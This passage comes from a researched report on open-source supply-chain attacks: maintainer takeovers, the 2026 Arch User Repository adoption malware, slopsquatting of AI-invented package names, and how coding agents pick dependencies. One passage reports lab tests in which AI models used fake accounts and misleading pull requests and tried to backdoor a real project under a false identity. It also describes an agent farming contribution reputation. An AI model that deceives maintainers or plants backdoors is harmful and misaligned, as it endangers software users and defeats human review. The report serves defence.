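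Tarr and Collin knew their code well, and Collin reworked some of the changes from Tan's apparent allies. The owner of an agent-written package may never have read its code, and would then be less likely to notice what a new maintainer does to it and perhaps have less reason to refuse one. But a package that an agent wrote last month has earned little trust for an attacker to exploit. The risk should grow if the package quietly gains users, as event-stream did after Tarr lost interest.

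### Judging a newcomer by the work

Collin could not check who Jia Tan was and could judge only the patches, which were good. Good patches never proved good intentions, but they took skill and many hours to write, so few attackers could build a record like Tan's, and those who could would not use it on a small project. With coding agents, building such a record takes much less skill and time.

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for Socket, received an email from an AI agent using the name Kai Gritun. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the agent identified itself as autonomous, claimed at least six merged pull requests on a project called OpenClaw and offered to contribute elsewhere. Socket called this "reputation farming" and warned that it could help prepare later attacks. Socket sells protection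 against such attacks, and a polite email that discloses its origin is much less serious than a backdoor. Still, the agent, like Tan, was using its record to approach a maintainer who had never heard of it.

People are doing the same for ordinary reasons. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, writes as a maintainer that employers value contributions and that AI makes them easy to fake. A person can ask a model to pick interesting projects, find problems in them and submit the fixes, without ever using the software. Neil suspects that this explains much of the past year's change in the contributions maintainers receive, but cannot tell which contributors are sincere. Maintainers would have the same trouble telling an attacker's early patches from a job-seeker's.

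*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had produced with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects, and found that maintainers merged about 84% of them. Developers often used the agent for tidying code, documentation and tests, the same sort of work Tan started with. An unknown agent might not be received as well, because the projects may already have known many of these developers. Still, the merge rate suggests that maintainers can no longer tell much about the effort behind a patch from its quality.

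Reading the patches more carefully would add to a review load that is already growing. GitHub acknowledged that problem in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), then gave projects new ways to limit what outsiders send. Chiang (2026) describes these restrictions in the column *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*, noting that since June a project can cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at once, and that since October it can automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who already have enough merged pull requests there. Jia Tan would have met both conditions for exemption.

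Chiang argues that such limits address the volume of contributions but not the problem of trust, since the malicious XZ releases came from an account the project already trusted. This seems right, though it is hardly a fault in a tool meant to save maintainers' time. The exemption only lifts a cap and doesn't give anyone the right to publish. The danger is that a tired owner might treat the same record as a reason to grant that right.

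In laboratory tests, current models have attempted the deceptive part as well. Gooding's *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts and misleading pull requests against simulated open-source projects during a hacking exercise. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor in a real project and used a false second identity when challenged. That identity played a similar role to Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens in the XZ Utils takeover. None of these accounts describes an agent that became a maintainer and then published harmful code to real users, so the complete sequence remains possible but undocumented.

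Making a contribution record easier to build matters most for small projects. An attacker relying on one patient person has to pick a target like XZ, but an attacker with many agents could help out on hundreds of minor packages and wait to see which owners grow tired. Those owners may also be less guarded. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which low-quality AI contributions hit large projects hardest, so their maintainers have had the most reason to become suspicious of strangers. The owner of a package with thirty users may get one offer of competent help in five years, and Tarr accepted such an offer immediately.

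The same tools might make that offer less tempting. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a maintainer of Perl packages describes using an AI system to fix security holes and bugs that had waited for years in 20 repositories. The maintainer reviewed and merged the results and published 58 releases. At about 27 pull requests a day, there was little time for each, but the maintainer rejects the charge of letting in unchecked code. Collin, who wanted to keep XZ going but lacked the capacity, could have used such help in 2022. It would have helped Tarr less, since he told Changelog that he did not want to think about his old packages even for the 20 minutes a pull request required.

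Some software collections let a newcomer take over an abandoned package without the previous owner's agreement, so an attacker there needs no track record. Nobody can talk Ana into sharing control of plain-dates, because she no longer reads her email, but an attacker could still take it over if its collection allows this.

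## Abandoned packages and the 2026 takeovers in the Arch User Repository

The danger of letting strangers take over abandoned packages depends on how many there are and whether the people who rely on them notice. Researchers have measured both, though mostly for popular software.

### How often owners leave

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,932 of the most starred projects on GitHub. It defined a project's key developers as, roughly, the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half its files. In 57% of the projects, this group was one person. In 315 projects (16%), all the key developers had left at some point. New key developers later revived 128 of those projects, and one was enough in 86% of the revivals.

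Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the newcomers, who stepped in mainly because they used the software themselves. The main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the repository. A collection that gives an abandoned package to anyone who asks removes the permission problem for attackers as well as honest newcomers.

The 16% probably understates how often small projects lose their owners. *Myth* (2024), which repeats the analysis on 36,464 projects, objects that very popular projects do not represent the average project, which is smaller. Avelino and colleagues also counted a developer as gone only if their last commit was at least a year older than the project's latest. As worded, this definition would miss plain-dates, because Ana's last commit is also the project's last.

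People who depend on an abandoned package usually keep using it. Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, followed 28,100 npm packages that had reached 10,000 downloads in at least one month between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its owner had said so, or if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years of none. By that strict test, owners abandoned 4,108 of the packages (15%). About 78,000 active GitHub projects depended directly on at least one of them. In a sample of 2,288 such projects, only 18% removed the abandoned package, after an average of 13.5 months. By comparison, 44% of projects installed a fix for a known security flaw.

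At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package when its owner had announced the end of maintenance as when the owner had stopped without saying so. A notice in the plain-dates README might have prompted Ben to replace the package, but Ana would have had to write the notice while she still cared enough to.

Doing nothing about an abandoned package can be reasonable. The 22 maintainers interviewed for *Designing Abandabot* said this depended on how deeply they had built the package into their own project, how important its function was, whether alternatives existed and what outside pressures they faced. Ben could reasonably leave forty lines of date formatting alone, but that decision would be harder to defend if a stranger could start publishing under the package's name.

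Only 3.4% of npm packages in 2020 met the threshold of 10,000 downloads in a month, so these figures leave out nearly all low-use software. Miller and colleagues suggest that abandonment may be more common among low-use packages. This seems likely, though abandonment is also harder to recognise in them.

### Finished or abandoned

A finished package, such as one that prints dates, may need no changes for years, so from outside it looks the same as an abandoned one. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) reports that about 61% of npm's 801,000 packages had gone twelve months without a release. The researchers warned that this figure overestimates abandonment, but they did not separate abandoned packages from completed ones because they considered the distinction ill-defined. Miller and colleagues excluded 7,124 packages, about a fifth of the widely used ones, partly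 because those packages' normal activity was too low to distinguish from abandonment.

Owners also sometimes come back. Among the key developers Avelino and colleagues studied, 18% had at some point gone more than a year between commits.

The cutoff can therefore change the result substantially. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) examined a catalogue of scientific software. It classed 18,030 projects as abandoned using a cutoff of one month without commits, and 8,010 of those projects using a cutoff of three years.

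Malviya Thakur and colleagues then asked trained students to examine 750 projects that had apparently resumed after a period of inactivity. For more than half of those with a real gap, the public record was too thin to explain why work had stopped. Among the 308 with an identifiable cause, the most common was reaching a stable release or a planned milestone (156 projects), followed by losing a maintainer or having one burn out (91). The sample favours better-known projects that later showed new activity, so the proportions may not hold for software that stayed inactive.

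Finished software may need more work when another program or platform changes, which was the most common identifiable reason for a revival. Only 28% of the 750 projects recovered for good. Another 32% recovered and then declined again, and in 11.5% the "revival" was at most five commits or the work of automated bots.

An attacker who wants to take over a package cares about whether anyone still controls its name and, if nobody does, how the collection chooses the next maintainer. Whether the code is finished matters little.

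### How adoption worked

Arch Linux, a Linux distribution, has its own official packages and also hosts the Arch User Repository (AUR), where any registered user can publish packages. An AUR package is mainly a short build script that downloads a program and builds it on the user's computer. Nobody at Arch has to approve the script before it is published, and the project tells users to read it themselves. Many users rely on helper programs that fetch and run the scripts for them.

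An AUR maintainer looks after the recipe and may have no role in developing the program it installs. A package can therefore be orphaned in the AUR while the program itself is well maintained.

Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Disables AUR Package Adoption Amid Malicious Takeovers* describes how an abandoned package usually gets a new maintainer. When a maintainer steps down, the AUR can list the package as orphaned. Another registered user can then adopt it and publish new build instructions. People who have the package installed receive the new maintainer's changes as an ordinary update.

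Other collections make it harder to take over an abandoned package. Nesbitt notes that PyPI and npm both have procedures for claiming an abandoned name, but that these routinely take longer than copying the code and publishing it under a new name. Fedora and Ubuntu let users publish in separate personal collections. Several commenters in a discussion that jwilk (2026) opened about the AUR attacks pointed out that a stranger cannot take over a package in such a collection merely because it has gone idle. The drawback is that users may have to choose between several copies of the same program, some of them neglected.

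An attacker had already abused adoption in 2018, when a user changed an orphaned package called acroread so that it downloaded and ran a hostile script (corbet, 2018, *Malware found in the Arch Linux AUR repository*). CNCF, a foundation for cloud software, classes the case as "malicious adoption" in its catalogue entry *acroread package compromised in AUR*. Moderators suspended the account and reversed the change, but strangers could still adopt orphaned packages in 2026.

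### The June attack

On 11 June 2026, Arch users began to report suspicious changes to packages. *Atomic Arch*, an analysis for the security company Guardsix (Coughlan, 2026), dates the earliest change to 9 June. The attackers had registered new accounts, adopted orphaned packages and added a command to the build scripts that installed a harmful npm package. They had numbered the npm package 1.4.2 to make it look established. It searched the computer for saved browser logins, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and with administrator rights it could hide itself from the tools people normally use to find it.

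getcommit.dev's *1,579 AUR Packages Were Taken Over Through the Adoption Process* (2026) emphasises that the attackers used the adoption procedure as Arch had designed it, so they did not have to break into the AUR. They did not change the original programs, so anyone who inspected only a program's source code would have found nothing wrong.

The harmful npm package relied on an install script. Since July, npm has blocked dependencies' install scripts by default. That change might have stopped this version of the attack, but it would not have prevented others, because whoever controls a build script can make it run almost any command.

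Volunteers searched the AUR for the name of the npm package. On 12 June the attackers switched to a different package and installation tool, and over the next two days they disguised the command so that a simple text search would miss it. Coughlan reports that the researcher Nicolas Boichat used an AI model running on local hardware to find the disguised versions.

Published counts of the affected packages range from about 400 to more than 1,900, mainly because people counted on different days. Robert (2026), an Arch user, gives a figure for the first wave, and bubbles.town (2026) gives one from about a week later.

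| Known affected packages | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 11 June | Robert |
| 1,579 | Evening of 12 June | getcommit.dev |
| 1,935 | About a week later | bubbles.town |
| 1,937 | 21 July | Coughlan, from Arch's list |

Some reports also divide the waves differently. It's FOSS's *Arch Linux Pulls the Plug on New AUR Registrations After Malware Flood* puts more than 1,500 packages in the first wave alone, while Robert and Coughlan reach that total only by adding the packages from 12 June. The highest figure is the best available for June as a whole, but it is incomplete. The Arch list included a warning that more packages might be missing. In August, forum member musdus (2026) explained in *Official feed of AUR packages deleted for malware?* that the makers of detection tools were still compiling their lists from a hand-kept note, an independent scanner and individual reports.

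The figure from bubbles.town was roughly 1.8% of the AUR, which implies about 107,000 packages in total. The attackers must have taken a higher share of the orphaned packages, since most of the 107,000 presumably had maintainers.

### Packages with no users

Many of the affected packages had hardly any users. In the first days of the attack, one Arch user counted 718 with none. *AURpocalypse now*, an article by the Linux news site LWN, said at the time that it was unclear how many people had run the harmful code, and the number is still unknown.

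Coughlan believes that the attackers looked for orphaned packages that people still had installed or that other packages still required. Some of the packages fit that description, but the attackers adopted 1,900 in nine days, which suggests they were not very selective. In *How (and not) to fix the AUR*, seth (2026), a long-standing member of the Arch forum, describes the typical target as an orphan that nobody cared enough to maintain.

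These packages were attacked despite their low use because each takeover took so little effort. The person behind Jia Tan spent more than two years on XZ Utils, while the AUR attackers took over more than 200 packages a day without writing a useful patch or persuading an owner. They had no reason to skip a package with five users, or even to check whether it had any. If five people had updated each of the 1,937 packages during the attack, the harmful code would have reached nearly 10,000 computers. Many of those would have belonged to programmers, whose access keys can give attackers access to other people's systems.

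The size of the attack also helped volunteers find it, because hundreds of old packages had suddenly changed maintainers and gained the same odd command. An attacker who adopted three packages and waited might have stayed hidden for longer.

People had written the build scripts for these packages, some of them for software that was already obsolete, and the published accounts do not describe a coding agent carrying out the attack. The case is relevant to agent-written software only because it shows what an attacker can do with a large stock of ownerless packages that are easy to take over. Coding agents are adding to that kind of stock. Socket's count of packages published on npm in May 2026 alone is nearly as large as the whole AUR.

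npm does not let a stranger adopt an abandoned package with a click. If the owner of an agent-written package forgets it the next day, the package stays in that owner's name, and an attacker has to steal the owner's credentials or find another way in. That makes a copy of the June attack much harder on npm. It also makes honest rescue harder, and a registry with millions of forgotten packages may come under pressure to simplify its procedure for taking them over.

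### Closing registration, then adoption

Arch's volunteers began by making it harder to open an account. They stopped registrations on 11 June and then reopened them behind Anubis, a check that makes each visitor's computer do a small calculation, according to LWN's article as quoted by a commenter in the discussion that jwilk opened. This did not keep the attackers out, because Anubis only makes creating millions of accounts take a lot of computation, and this attack needed very few. Coughlan lists 14 AUR accounts. If the attackers used few others, each account adopted about 140 packages, and a limit on adoptions per account would probably have slowed them more than any check at registration.

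On 12 June, Arch Linux warned in *Active AUR malicious packages incident* that users might have trouble creating accounts and creating, adopting or updating packages while it worked on a more permanent solution. It also asked users to read every change to a build script before installing.

Arch closed registrations again on 15 June, or 16 June by some accounts. FOSS Force's *New Attack Puts Arch's AUR Into Lockdown… Again* (2026) credits this with finally bringing the attack under control. The closure may have helped, but the timing leaves room for doubt. In its earlier report, *AUR Registrations Blocked Amid Ongoing Malware Mess* (2026), FOSS Force had heard of no newly poisoned packages since early on Sunday 14 June, before anyone had noticed the closure. Coughlan says attackers adopted about 400 packages after Arch had closed registrations at some point during the attack. They had probably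 kept some accounts in reserve.

Closing registration also didn't stop people who already had accounts. On 21 June, *Русский спам и мат заполонили AUR-ресурс Arch Linux* (Antipov, 2026) reported a separate wave of Russian spam and obscenities in AUR packages. Registration had been closed for almost a week, so the vandals presumably already had accounts or had got into other people's.

Registrations reopened on 13 July with minor restrictions, which an LWN journalist quoted by FOSS Force called "apparently ineffective". *Arch Linux вновь атакуют через AUR, а проект покинул разработчик Foxboron* (2026), a Russian news report, says the attacks resumed on 29 July, starting with a package called openconnect-sso. braincap.ro (2026) puts the total at more than 200 packages and says the attackers either adopted orphaned packages or broke into the accounts of existing maintainers.

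On 30 July, seven weeks after the first reports, Robin Candau announced on the project's mailing list that the Arch team had disabled adoption altogether. Adoption was the route the attackers had used most. The team had good reason to hesitate, because honest users also rescue neglected packages by adopting them. While adoption is disabled, nobody else can readily repair a package after its maintainer steps down.

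Arch gave no date for restoring adoption. Linux Adictos' *Arch Linux strengthens AUR security with new restrictions*, a later but undated report, describes it as still disabled. It adds that Arch had cut the time before a package counts as orphaned from 90 days to 30, to let new maintainers take over sooner under stricter review. If that is right, the change will increase the number of orphaned packages, and it makes sense only if the review works. Thirty days is also short compared with how long developers can be away, since the median gap in the scientific projects that recovered for good was about three months.

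### Who would check the newcomers

Arch users had been arguing about better rules since the first days of the attack. On 12 June, Twoja-Stara (2026) proposed on the project's mailing list, in *Proposal*, that the whole AUR be made read-only until volunteers had removed the malware. Several people thought this was too harsh because it would also stop established maintainers from updating packages that nobody had attacked. They preferred to change the rules for adopting packages.

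Iyán Méndez Veiga suggested requiring an account to be a day old before it could submit a new package and a week old before it could adopt an orphaned one. This would add no work for the volunteers. Méndez Veiga acknowledged that it would not stop attackers who used stolen accounts or were willing to wait. For example, under this rule anyone who registered on 13 July could have adopted packages from 20 July, nine days before the new wave began.

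Other proposals required human review. One user wanted moderators to approve both the adoption of a package and the new maintainer's first change before either took effect. Another asked whether Arch needed automatic adoption at all, since people already had to file a request to have a package declared orphaned and could also file one to adopt it. That user had adopted several packages and would not have minded the wait, but worried that the volunteers might not be able to handle all the requests.

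Rankin (2026) proposed holding back a new user's first ten or so changes, and any others in the first month, until a moderator had reviewed them. Rankin argued that this would take no more of the moderators' time than removing malware and banning accounts afterwards. That may be true in a month like June, but in a quiet month moderators would still have to review every honest newcomer's changes, and there would be little cleanup to avoid. The argument is much stronger if attacks have become normal, as Rankin thought they had.

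A member of the list pointed out that checking only the first changes would also miss an attacker who behaved well until the moderators had approved the adoption and then published something harmful, as right9ctrl did after taking over event-stream. Even so, reviewing adoption requests could have helped in June without anyone reading much code. In August, a forum user called cryptearth argued that a person handling the requests might have wondered why an unknown account wanted so many old, unrelated packages.

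Checking every package in the AUR would take far more work. Reading 107,000 build scripts once, at five minutes each, would take about 8,900 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, and every update would need checking again. In the same forum thread, seth rejects having trusted users vet them all, arguing that it would be easier for them to make official packages instead. The same user doesn't expect AI models to replace human readers. Finding variants of a known attack, as Boichat's model did, is easier than recognising any kind of malware, and a model's result is still not proof.

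Instead, seth wants the AUR to deliberately break its own build scripts in a way that users can easily fix once they open the file. People who install packages without reading the scripts would then have to read them or stop using the AUR. This puts the work on users, who greatly outnumber the moderators. But one package can bring in many others, and Coughlan points out that the commands scroll past faster than anyone can read them.

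Another of seth's suggestions was to contact the maintainers of packages that look neglected and remove a package if nobody responds or updates it within three months. This would leave fewer ownerless packages for an attacker to take over. But cryptearth objected that a finished program, such as a solitaire game with fixed rules, may never need another version, and that its maintainer should not have to publish one every so often just to show they are still active. Another member, loqs, answered that Arch's own project to rebuild old packages kept finding ones that newer programming tools could no longer build. Both points seem right. A reply to an email would show that someone is still there without a pointless release, but it would not show that the package still works.

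None of the adoption rules would cover packages that attackers create from scratch. Markovic (2026) reported in *Fake Arch Linux AUR packages exploit typos to run malware* that in October, attackers uploaded new packages imitating yay and paru, two popular AUR helpers.

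## Package names that attackers imitate and AI models invent

Whoever uploaded the fake yay and paru packages in October 2026 relied on typing mistakes, so they did not need an orphaned package or a tired owner. Publishing a harmful package under a name easily mistaken for a real one is called typosquatting. One of the fake packages was called yyay. According to Markovic, it pointed to the same source files as the real yay, so it looked like an ordinary repackaging. But its installation file also downloaded a script and ran it with full control of the computer.

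James Smith, an Arch user, reported the uploads to the project's mailing list on 13 October. Andreas Reichel, who maintains AUR packages, then found that the attacker had left the usual installation functions empty and put the harmful command outside them, where someone skimming the file could miss it. Another maintainer banned the account and deleted all its packages less than an hour after Smith's message, but the packages had been up for some time before he reported them.

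Hardly anyone would have installed yyay on purpose, but a typosquatted package needs no reputation of its own, because the people who install it think they are installing something else. An attacker can therefore use a package with no real users to reach the users of a popular one. Wrong names are common enough to make this worthwhile. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) gives the example of sklearn, an obsolete Python package whose page tells visitors to install scikit-learn instead. It still had about 1.8 million downloads in a month. Automated servers probably account for many of those, but somebody had to write the wrong name into the servers' settings.

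### Names that belong to no package

In slopsquatting, the wrong package name comes from an AI model. Models write code by predicting what is likely to come next, so they can produce a plausible name that belongs to no package. For example, when asked for code to set up a monitoring tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loaded two packages, @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node and @opentelemetry/auto. Only the first exists. The second is harmless because npm reserves names beginning with @opentelemetry for one owner, but anyone can register most other invented names. Once someone does, a developer who follows the model's suggestion will install whatever that person has published.

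Security researcher Bar Lanyado documented the problem in 2023. In *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Nesbitt recalls telling Seth Larson in April 2025 that it needed a good name. Larson suggested "slopsquatting".

Most later work builds on an experiment that Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) reported in *We Have a Package for You!* and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models a large set of programming questions, some from the help site Stack Overflow and some that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, which referred to packages 2.23 million times. Of those references, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist. This rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, which anyone can download and run.

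An attacker can't do much with a name that a model invents only once. The 440,445 invented references were spread over 205,474 different names, or about two per name. To see whether the same names came back, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name returned all ten times in 43% of cases and never returned in 39%. Some invented names are therefore close to random, while others recur often enough that an attacker could register one and wait for a model to suggest it again.

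Only 7% of the outputs contained installation commands. The researchers got most of these names by asking each model which packages its code or the original question required. A developer facing an error message might do the same, but a model asked for a list may name packages that its code never uses. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the 19.7% figure is weak evidence about the models people use now.

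### Newer models

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same questions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The best commercial model in the earlier experiment had invented 3.6%, so commercial models had barely improved. DeepSeek's open model, however, now did about as well as its commercial rivals.

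These rates are lower than the ones Churilov first published, partly because some names counted as invented came from correct code. A Python program loads scikit-learn under the name sklearn, for example, so a correct line can seem to name the wrong package. Churilov removed such cases and checked every remaining name against the live registries, which lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

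Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages.

| Models | Tested by | Share of package references that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Open models from 2023–24 | Spracklen and colleagues | 21.7% |
| Commercial models from 2023–24 | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.2% |
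| Five leading models from 2025–26 | Churilov | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model | *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* | 39.2% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Spracklen and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model of the same size and measured a rate of 13.6%, the lowest among their open models. Different questions, languages and counting rules can apparently change a rate almost threefold.

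All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. This is more worrying than the average rate because an attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of the names (54) were one character away from a real package, so slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap. Registries can block such names. PyPI already prohibits some names and treats some spelling variants as the same name. Its security team told Churilov that, of more than a hundred names on an earlier version of the list, these rules left 41 open to registration.

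Attackers seem to have registered few of the invented names. Of 2,282 names that at least one model had invented, 25 had an owner about six months later. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, whose owners may be attackers, researchers reserving names, or ordinary developers. An agent asked to publish a small tool might even choose the same plausible name that another model invents. That model's recommendation would then lead to a real package with a single owner and no other users.

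Churilov had uploaded the list of shared names by mistake, so it was public for most of that period. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each case. The similar rates are reassuring, but the comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. Churilov also found that the models still suggested at least 23 names whose packages had once contained malware.

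### Agents that look names up

Churilov's models answered from memory, but an agent can run an installation command, see that the package does not exist and try another name before its user notices the mistake.

In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) recorded how two current agents choose package versions. They gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and to OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For npm and PyPI, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest version from the registry, and they never chose an outdated one. For Maven, the Java registry, Opus looked up current versions in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. For GitHub Actions, which has no command for fetching the latest version, both agents relied on memory and chose an outdated version every time.

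So current agents often consult a registry, but whether they do depends heavily on the tools they have. The experiment counted outdated versions, and its tasks called for the most downloaded packages, whose names a model is least likely to get wrong. It therefore does not measure how often agents end up with an invented name.

Looking up a name also fails to catch slopsquatting because, as Spracklen and colleagues pointed out, the package exists once an attacker has registered the invented name. By Churilov's figures, about 99% of the invented names would have produced a harmless error six months later, and the remaining 1% would have installed something. That is still a large reduction in risk, unless attackers concentrate on the names that models invent most often.

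An agent may also notice that a package name looks wrong. Bagmar and Saraf tested this with nine combinations of a model and the program that runs it, using projects whose instructions contained a wrong package name. The agents caught obvious misspellings before installing anything in 268 of 270 runs, and plausible variants of real names in 217 of 270. Results for the plausible variants ranged from 2 of 30 runs for one combination to 30 of 30 for others, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

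Across the tests of single wrong names, the agents failed to prevent installation 91 times. In 68 of those cases they warned about the problem afterwards, when a harmful package could already have run its code. The wrong names came from the instructions, so the experiment did not test whether agents doubt names they have invented themselves. They might do worse with those, since the model that invented a name would also tend to judge it plausible. However, Spracklen and colleagues found that three of four older models, when asked directly, could tell their own invented names from real ones more than 75% of the time.

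### The August 2026 npm campaign

In early August 2026, an attacker published more than 700 harmful packages on npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware was the first to report the campaign and called it slopsquatting in the title of its report, *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. The packages were disguised as small software kits, many of them for mobile payments, and downloaded a program that could give the attacker control of the computer.

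Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) gave the campaign its usual name and counted 846 "components". OpenSourceMalware was tracking 788 packages. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 865 items from 789 different packages. The counts probably differ because some companies counted packages and others counted each version, so the best figure for package names is about 790.

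The evidence that AI models invented these names is very weak. OpenSourceMalware suggests that the names were either taken from AI inventions or randomly generated as imitations, but it tests neither possibility. Sonatype describes automated combinations of recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later"), with other words, and does not mention invented names. One package was called dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery, which a model seems unlikely to recommend to someone who asks for a payment tool.

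In principle, one could test whether the attacker used names that AI models invent by asking several models for payment code and checking whether any of the 790 names come up. Churilov's data offers a rough substitute, because the six-month check covered August. Of 536 npm names that the models had invented, only three were registered in that time, and only one of those had a malware record. If the attacker had worked from names that leading models commonly invent, more of them would probably have been registered. But Churilov's questions covered programming in general, and the attacker could have used a different model.

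Some of the names look more like those of a company's internal components. Companies often keep private packages, and a badly configured tool may instead fetch a public package with the same name. A researcher used this trick, known as dependency confusion, to get into Apple's and Microsoft's systems in 2021. OpenSourceMalware noticed references to Russian financial companies in the malware and suspects a link to an earlier campaign that targeted such companies. Dependency confusion would fit those clues, but nobody has shown that it was the aim either.

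The packages that OpenSourceMalware analysed had no install scripts. Their code ran when a program loaded them, so npm's new block on install scripts would not have stopped it. Neither company says how many people installed the packages, and a package with an obscure name that no person or model ever suggests may have had no victims.

### Hiding among harmless packages

The August attacker put only a few packages on each of many disposable accounts and varied the code slightly. Removing one account left most of the packages in place, and a search for exact copies of the code could miss the variants. Sonatype adds that npm may have to identify and review each account and package separately while new ones keep arriving. Sonatype sells tools for detecting such packages, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out this difficulty, but the Arch volunteers faced much the same problem in June.

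Harmless packages make harmful ones harder to find, even when nobody intends them as cover. TechRadar's *Thousands of fake packages flood npm registry in major attack* reports that the security company Endor Labs found more than 43,000 junk packages, about 1% of npm, that had stayed up for almost two years. At least 11 accounts had published them, possibly to collect rewards from a scheme that pays open-source developers. If so many obviously useless packages can stay up that long, a harmful one among them could go unnoticed without looking very convincing.

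Coding agents could make harmful packages harder to find simply by publishing many more ordinary ones, because name checkers flag some harmless packages by mistake. *ConfuGuard* (2025) describes a detector for imitated names that wrongly flags 13% of harmless packages, which its developers present as a large improvement on earlier tools. Suppose 10,000 new packages have names resembling popular ones, and 100 of them are harmful. Even if the detector caught all 100, it would also flag about 1,290 harmless packages, so a reviewer would find one harmful package in every 14 flagged. If another 10,000 harmless lookalikes arrived, that would fall to one in 27, with no change in the number of attacks.

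Package names are often similar for innocent reasons. Preact, a well-known alternative to the React toolkit, has a name only one letter longer. *AgentGuard* (2026) explains that tools that compare only names struggle to distinguish attacks from harmless packages with related purposes. Developers of newer detectors therefore added information such as a package's description and maintainers, but most assumed that this information would be truthful. An attacker can copy a description from the real package.

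*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tests a checker for small models that run on a user's own computer. The checker examined 823 suggested packages and flagged 179. About half of those did not exist on PyPI, and the rest existed but had suspicious-looking details. The paper describes the existing ones as squatted names or low-quality lookalikes, but at least one, taskgraph, is a legitimate package from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

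The agents in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment raised no false alarms on projects with correct instructions. The projects were few and simple, though, and agents that see thousands of unfamiliar but genuine package names may behave differently.

Sharma and colleagues built a stricter check, also called YUL, which stops an agent from adding a dependency that does not exist or is out of date. When the agents chose an outdated version, YUL led them to the latest one in 93% of cases for Opus and 96% for DeepSeek. It catches mistakes well but is a poor defence against attackers, because a registered slopsquatted package exists and its latest version is the harmful one. Insisting on the latest release would also have directed agents to the poisoned version of arrayref in August.

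Models can also learn to invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues retrained an older DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages, and its rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. But the share of standard programming problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 51% to 25%.

### Do agents choose obscure packages?

Most packages that agents install are real and are not malware. They may still be neglected, and two security companies disagree about whether agents make this more likely.

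Snyk's *The 89% Problem* (2026) argues that AI models are reviving a "dormant majority" of about 6.3 million packages, which appear in roughly 0% of software projects. By this threshold, almost 90% of open-source packages are low-use. Snyk reasons that people choose packages with a good reputation, while models draw on everything in their training data, including abandoned experiments. Snyk counts the dormant packages but not how often models recommend them. The only recommendation it documents is for gorilla/sessions, a Go package that had been widely used and that its owners had archived, so it is an example of an abandoned package, not an obscure one.

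Staltz, writing for Socket, takes the opposite view, that the packages AI chooses are "by and large better than what humans would choose". The evidence is two charts, which show that Google searches for tools for picking dates on web pages have fallen by about 80% since 2024, while downloads of one popular package, react-datepicker, have kept growing. This is consistent with agents choosing well-known packages and people no longer searching for them, but the charts do not compare the quality of agents' choices with people's.

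Snyk sells checks on the health of packages. Both Snyk and Socket end by recommending automated checks of the kind they sell, so readers can't use commercial interest to decide which company is right.

In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025), who have nothing to sell, examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents. Only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency. The most common additions were mainstream packages, such as requests, numpy and pandas for Python. This finding is closer to Staltz's account than to Snyk's.

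The 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies from 1,119 different packages. In Python, the ten most common packages accounted for only about 14% of additions. The rest could be reputable specialist tools or forgotten experiments, and Twist and Zhang did not measure how widely they were used. Much of the variety came from a few pull requests that set up entire new projects.

Agents' choices probably matter most in new projects, and the study covers few of them. Its repositories all had more than 100 GitHub stars, so most already had dependencies and probably people who would question a strange addition. When someone asks an agent to build a booking site from scratch, the agent may choose every package, and the user may not know what a package is. Snyk's claim could therefore be right for new projects even if it is wrong for established ones.

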